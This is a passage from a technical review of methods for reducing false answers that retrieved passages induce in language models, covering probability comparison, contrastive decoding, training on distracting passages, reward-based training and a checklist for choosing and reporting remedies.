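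Other kinds of prompting have also had little success. Lee and colleagues used a prompt designed to make models find and reason over the relevant documents, and it changed two Qwen models' average scores by between −6% and +2%. They also tried three methods that refine the prompt automatically or keep notes for later use. None helped noticeably, and some removed information the task needed. Solved examples can make the problem worse. Yoran and colleagues found that examples with search results lowered accuracy by more than 2 points on average compared with examples without them, even when the new question came with a search result.

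### Comparing answers with and without the passage

A context-induced false answer always differs from the model's closed-book answer, so a system that asks each question both with and without the context can find every case where one may have occurred. When the two answers differ, the system has to choose between them.

In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou compare a model's closed-book answer with its answer when given the passage, and keep the one whose tokens have the higher average probability. This is reasonable because models followed a passage less often when their closed-book answer had a higher probability. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

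Comparing the two answers' probabilities directly favors the answer given with the passage, however, because the two sets of probabilities are distributed differently. Wu, Wu and Zou correct for this by comparing percentiles. Suppose a closed-book answer has a probability of 0.70, which is higher than 75% of the model's closed-book answers, and the answer with the passage has a probability of 0.90, which is higher than only 30% of its answers with passages. The direct method keeps the answer with the passage, while the percentile method keeps the closed-book answer.

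They tested both methods on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. Each passage contained either the correct answer or an altered one. The table covers cases where either the passage or the closed-book answer was right, but not both.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Followed a false passage | Kept a wrong answer despite a gold passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61.5% | 61% | 4% |
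| GPT-4o | Direct | 69.3% | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Percentile | 75.4% | 21% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 53.9% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Direct | 59.6% | 51% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | Percentile | 70.1% | 22% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 50.0% | 53% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Direct | 55.6% | 47% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Percentile | 64.9% | 22% | 38% |

(The last two columns are twice the published values. The paper's table of corrections gives error rates half as large as those in its main results, evidently because it divides by all the cases instead of only the relevant half.)

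The percentile method cuts GPT-4o's rate of following false passages by about two-thirds, but the model also rejects more correct passages. The test gives false and correct passages equal weight, whereas most passages in a well-run search system are true. On these figures, the method reduces GPT-4o's errors only if the passage is wrong in at least a quarter of the cases where it disagrees with the model's own answer.

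The test included no out-of-scope passages, so its results may not apply to them. The method also requires access to token probabilities and roughly doubles the number of answers the model must generate. It will fail when the model is highly certain of a wrong answer, which Simhi and colleagues found in 10% to 40% of errors on known questions.

### Contrasting the model with a misled copy

Another approach changes the probabilities at every token. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, trained a copy of a model on 10,000 false answers. They then favored tokens that the original model found more probable than the copy did:

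score of a token = β × log(probability in the original) − log(probability in the misled copy)

The setting β controls how much weight the original model gets. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many times the basketball player Derrick Rose won the NBA's most valuable player award, and the correct answer is once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original gives "Two" a probability of 0.45 and "One" 0.40, while the copy gives them 0.60 and 0.20. With β set to 1, the scores depend on the ratios 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 and 0.40/0.20 = 2, so "One" scores higher.

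Using ratios alone could favor rare tokens that make no sense. A nonsense token with a probability of 0.001 in the original and 0.0001 in the copy has a ratio of 10 and would rank above both answers. The method therefore considers only tokens whose score in the original is reasonably close to that of its top choice.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama2-7B-Chat scored the best answer highest on 46.3% of questions with the method, up from 37.6% without it. Mistral-7B-Instruct improved from 39.1% to 58.5%. Performance on three general tests hardly changed. The gain was much smaller on written biographies, where the share of correct facts rose from 63.8% to 66.3%. With a misleading prompt in place of the trained copy, the method raised the TruthfulQA score by only 0.25 points. Answers take about 1.6 times as long to generate with the full method.

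None of these tests put a passage before the question. The method may not help with context-induced false answers, because a copy trained on general falsehoods won't necessarily favor the lure in a given passage. Zhang, Cui and colleagues also describe an earlier method that makes a model rely more on the passage by contrasting the model's probabilities with and without it. If the passage is out of scope, this would probably strengthen the lure.

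### Training on distracting passages

Further training can teach a model when to ignore a passage. Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on 1,000 single-step questions, each with the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage. Training took at most a few hours. Given random passages, the trained model did about as well as one trained and tested without any passages. Compared with a model trained only on top search results, it scored 3.2 points higher on random passages and 0.2 higher on top results, so the varied training data helped mainly when the passages were irrelevant.

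Amiraz and colleagues used harder passages to train two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. Half the questions had one useful passage and the four most distracting ones the researchers could find or generate. The other half had only distracting passages, but the training still required the correct answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on ordinary search results. The table shows accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, with reranked search results as the comparison.

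| Test set | Useful passage in prompt? | No training | Trained on search results | Trained on hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | No | 12.8% | 19.9% | 32.0% |
| Natural Questions | Yes | 56.7% | 63.2% | 59.8% |
| PopQA | No | 8.7% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| PopQA | Yes | 61.3% | 75.1% | 71.2% |
| TriviaQA | No | 39.8% | 58.4% | 68.9% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 86.4% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| WebQuestions | No | 19.0% | 30.4% | 36.8% |
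| WebQuestions | Yes | 53.8% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

Training on hard passages helps most when the prompt contains nothing useful and the model has to answer from memory. When the prompt contains a useful passage, training on hard passages does up to 4 points worse than training on search results, though still better than no training. The paper's headline gain of up to 7.5% in overall accuracy over ordinary training comes from the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. The 8B model gained at most 2.6 points over the better of the two comparison sets, and lost 0.8 points on PopQA.

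These scores don't measure how many context-induced false answers the training prevented, because Amiraz and colleagues didn't first select questions that the models could answer. One-third of the test passages came from the same methods as the hard training passages.

Training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge can make it guess. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues trained Llama2-7B-Chat on 3,500 true biographies, the share of new biographies it attempted rose from 37.5% to 99.5%, and the share of correct facts fell from 63.8% to 28.7%. Yoran and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out single-step questions that a larger model couldn't answer. It would be safer to use only questions that the model being trained reliably answers alone. For the rest, the training data could teach the model to abstain when no passage helps.

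### Rewarding a model for finding the useful text

Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to generate answers that earn rewards. One version rewarded only correct final answers. In the second, called Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), the model also had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information from the prompt while reasoning. It earned an extra reward if a judge model found that the copied or paraphrased information matched the reference text.

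The table gives ordinary averages over the three factual sets, with hard negatives in the prompt. Fine-tuning here means training the model to imitate correct answers. The scores for the untrained Qwen models differ from those in the paper's main results, apparently because the researchers trained different versions of the models.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
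|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 18.4 | 48.3 |
| Prompting | 27.7 | 17.1 | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Reward for the answer | 27.4 | 36.1 | 51.4 |
| Reward for the answer and RARE | 29.7 | 32.7 | 53.2 |

Fine-tuning made all three models worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing earlier abilities. Fine-tuning had improved models in the two previous studies, which trained them only on question answering with retrieved passages. Reinforcement learning helped the DeepSeek model a lot, but rewarding the answer alone worked better for that model than combining that reward with RARE. On the largest model, RARE beat simple prompting by less than half a point.

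Lee and colleagues conclude that RARE consistently beats the simpler reward, but they base this on harmonic means over all eleven sets. One of those means appears to be wrong. The paper reports a gain of 55% for Qwen3-4B with random documents, while the scores in that row give about 25%. RARE is designed to teach a model to find helpful text in the prompt, and the experiments don't show whether it helps a model recall a fact when the prompt contains no such text.

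### Altering attention heads

Switching off the entrainment heads that Zheng and Shi studied, or masking the intrusion heads in *The Intrusion Pathway*, requires access to the model's internals and has recovered little accuracy on remembered facts. Blocking copied words also can't fix every error, because some wrong answers don't appear in the passage. Yoran and colleagues found that Llama-2-13B's wrong answers on Natural Questions appeared in the passage 77% of the time when the model was given low-ranked search results, but only 37% of the time when it was given random passages.

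### Choosing a remedy

The right choice depends on which passages cause the errors and how much a wrong answer costs. A reasonable order is to start with remedies that leave the model unchanged:

1. Decide how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a correct one. This sets the value of c.
2. Test the model on questions it reliably answers alone, using gold, out-of-scope and false passages, and gold passages paired with each misleading kind in both orders. Include a separate group of questions it can't answer, because abstaining is more useful there.
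3. If out-of-scope passages cause the errors, check entity, date and place, remove the passages that fail, and let the model answer without them. Choose a checking model that rejects most out-of-scope passages and keeps the gold ones.
4. If false passages cause the errors, improve the sources. For important questions, also get an answer without the passage and send disagreements to a person or, if probabilities are available, to the percentile method.
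5. Add an instruction to abstain only if c exceeds the threshold calculated from the system's own error rates and its usual mixture of passages.
6. If too many errors remain and the weights are available, train the model on a mixture of useful, distracting and random passages.
7. Test the complete system on new questions, and keep a remedy only if it raises the share of correct answers minus c times the share of wrong ones.

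A low lure rate means little without the other results, since a system that always abstains has a lure rate of zero. A report on a remedy should therefore give these figures before and after the change:

- the shares of correct answers, lures, abstentions and other wrong answers, which should add up to 100%;
- the same four shares with no passage, with only a useful passage, with only a misleading one, and with both;
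- separate results for out-of-scope and false passages, and for each order when the prompt contains two passages;
- the number of questions the model reliably answered alone, and its error rate when asked them again without a passage;
- the share of gold passages that a filter removed by mistake;
- the added time per answer, and the number of extra model runs.
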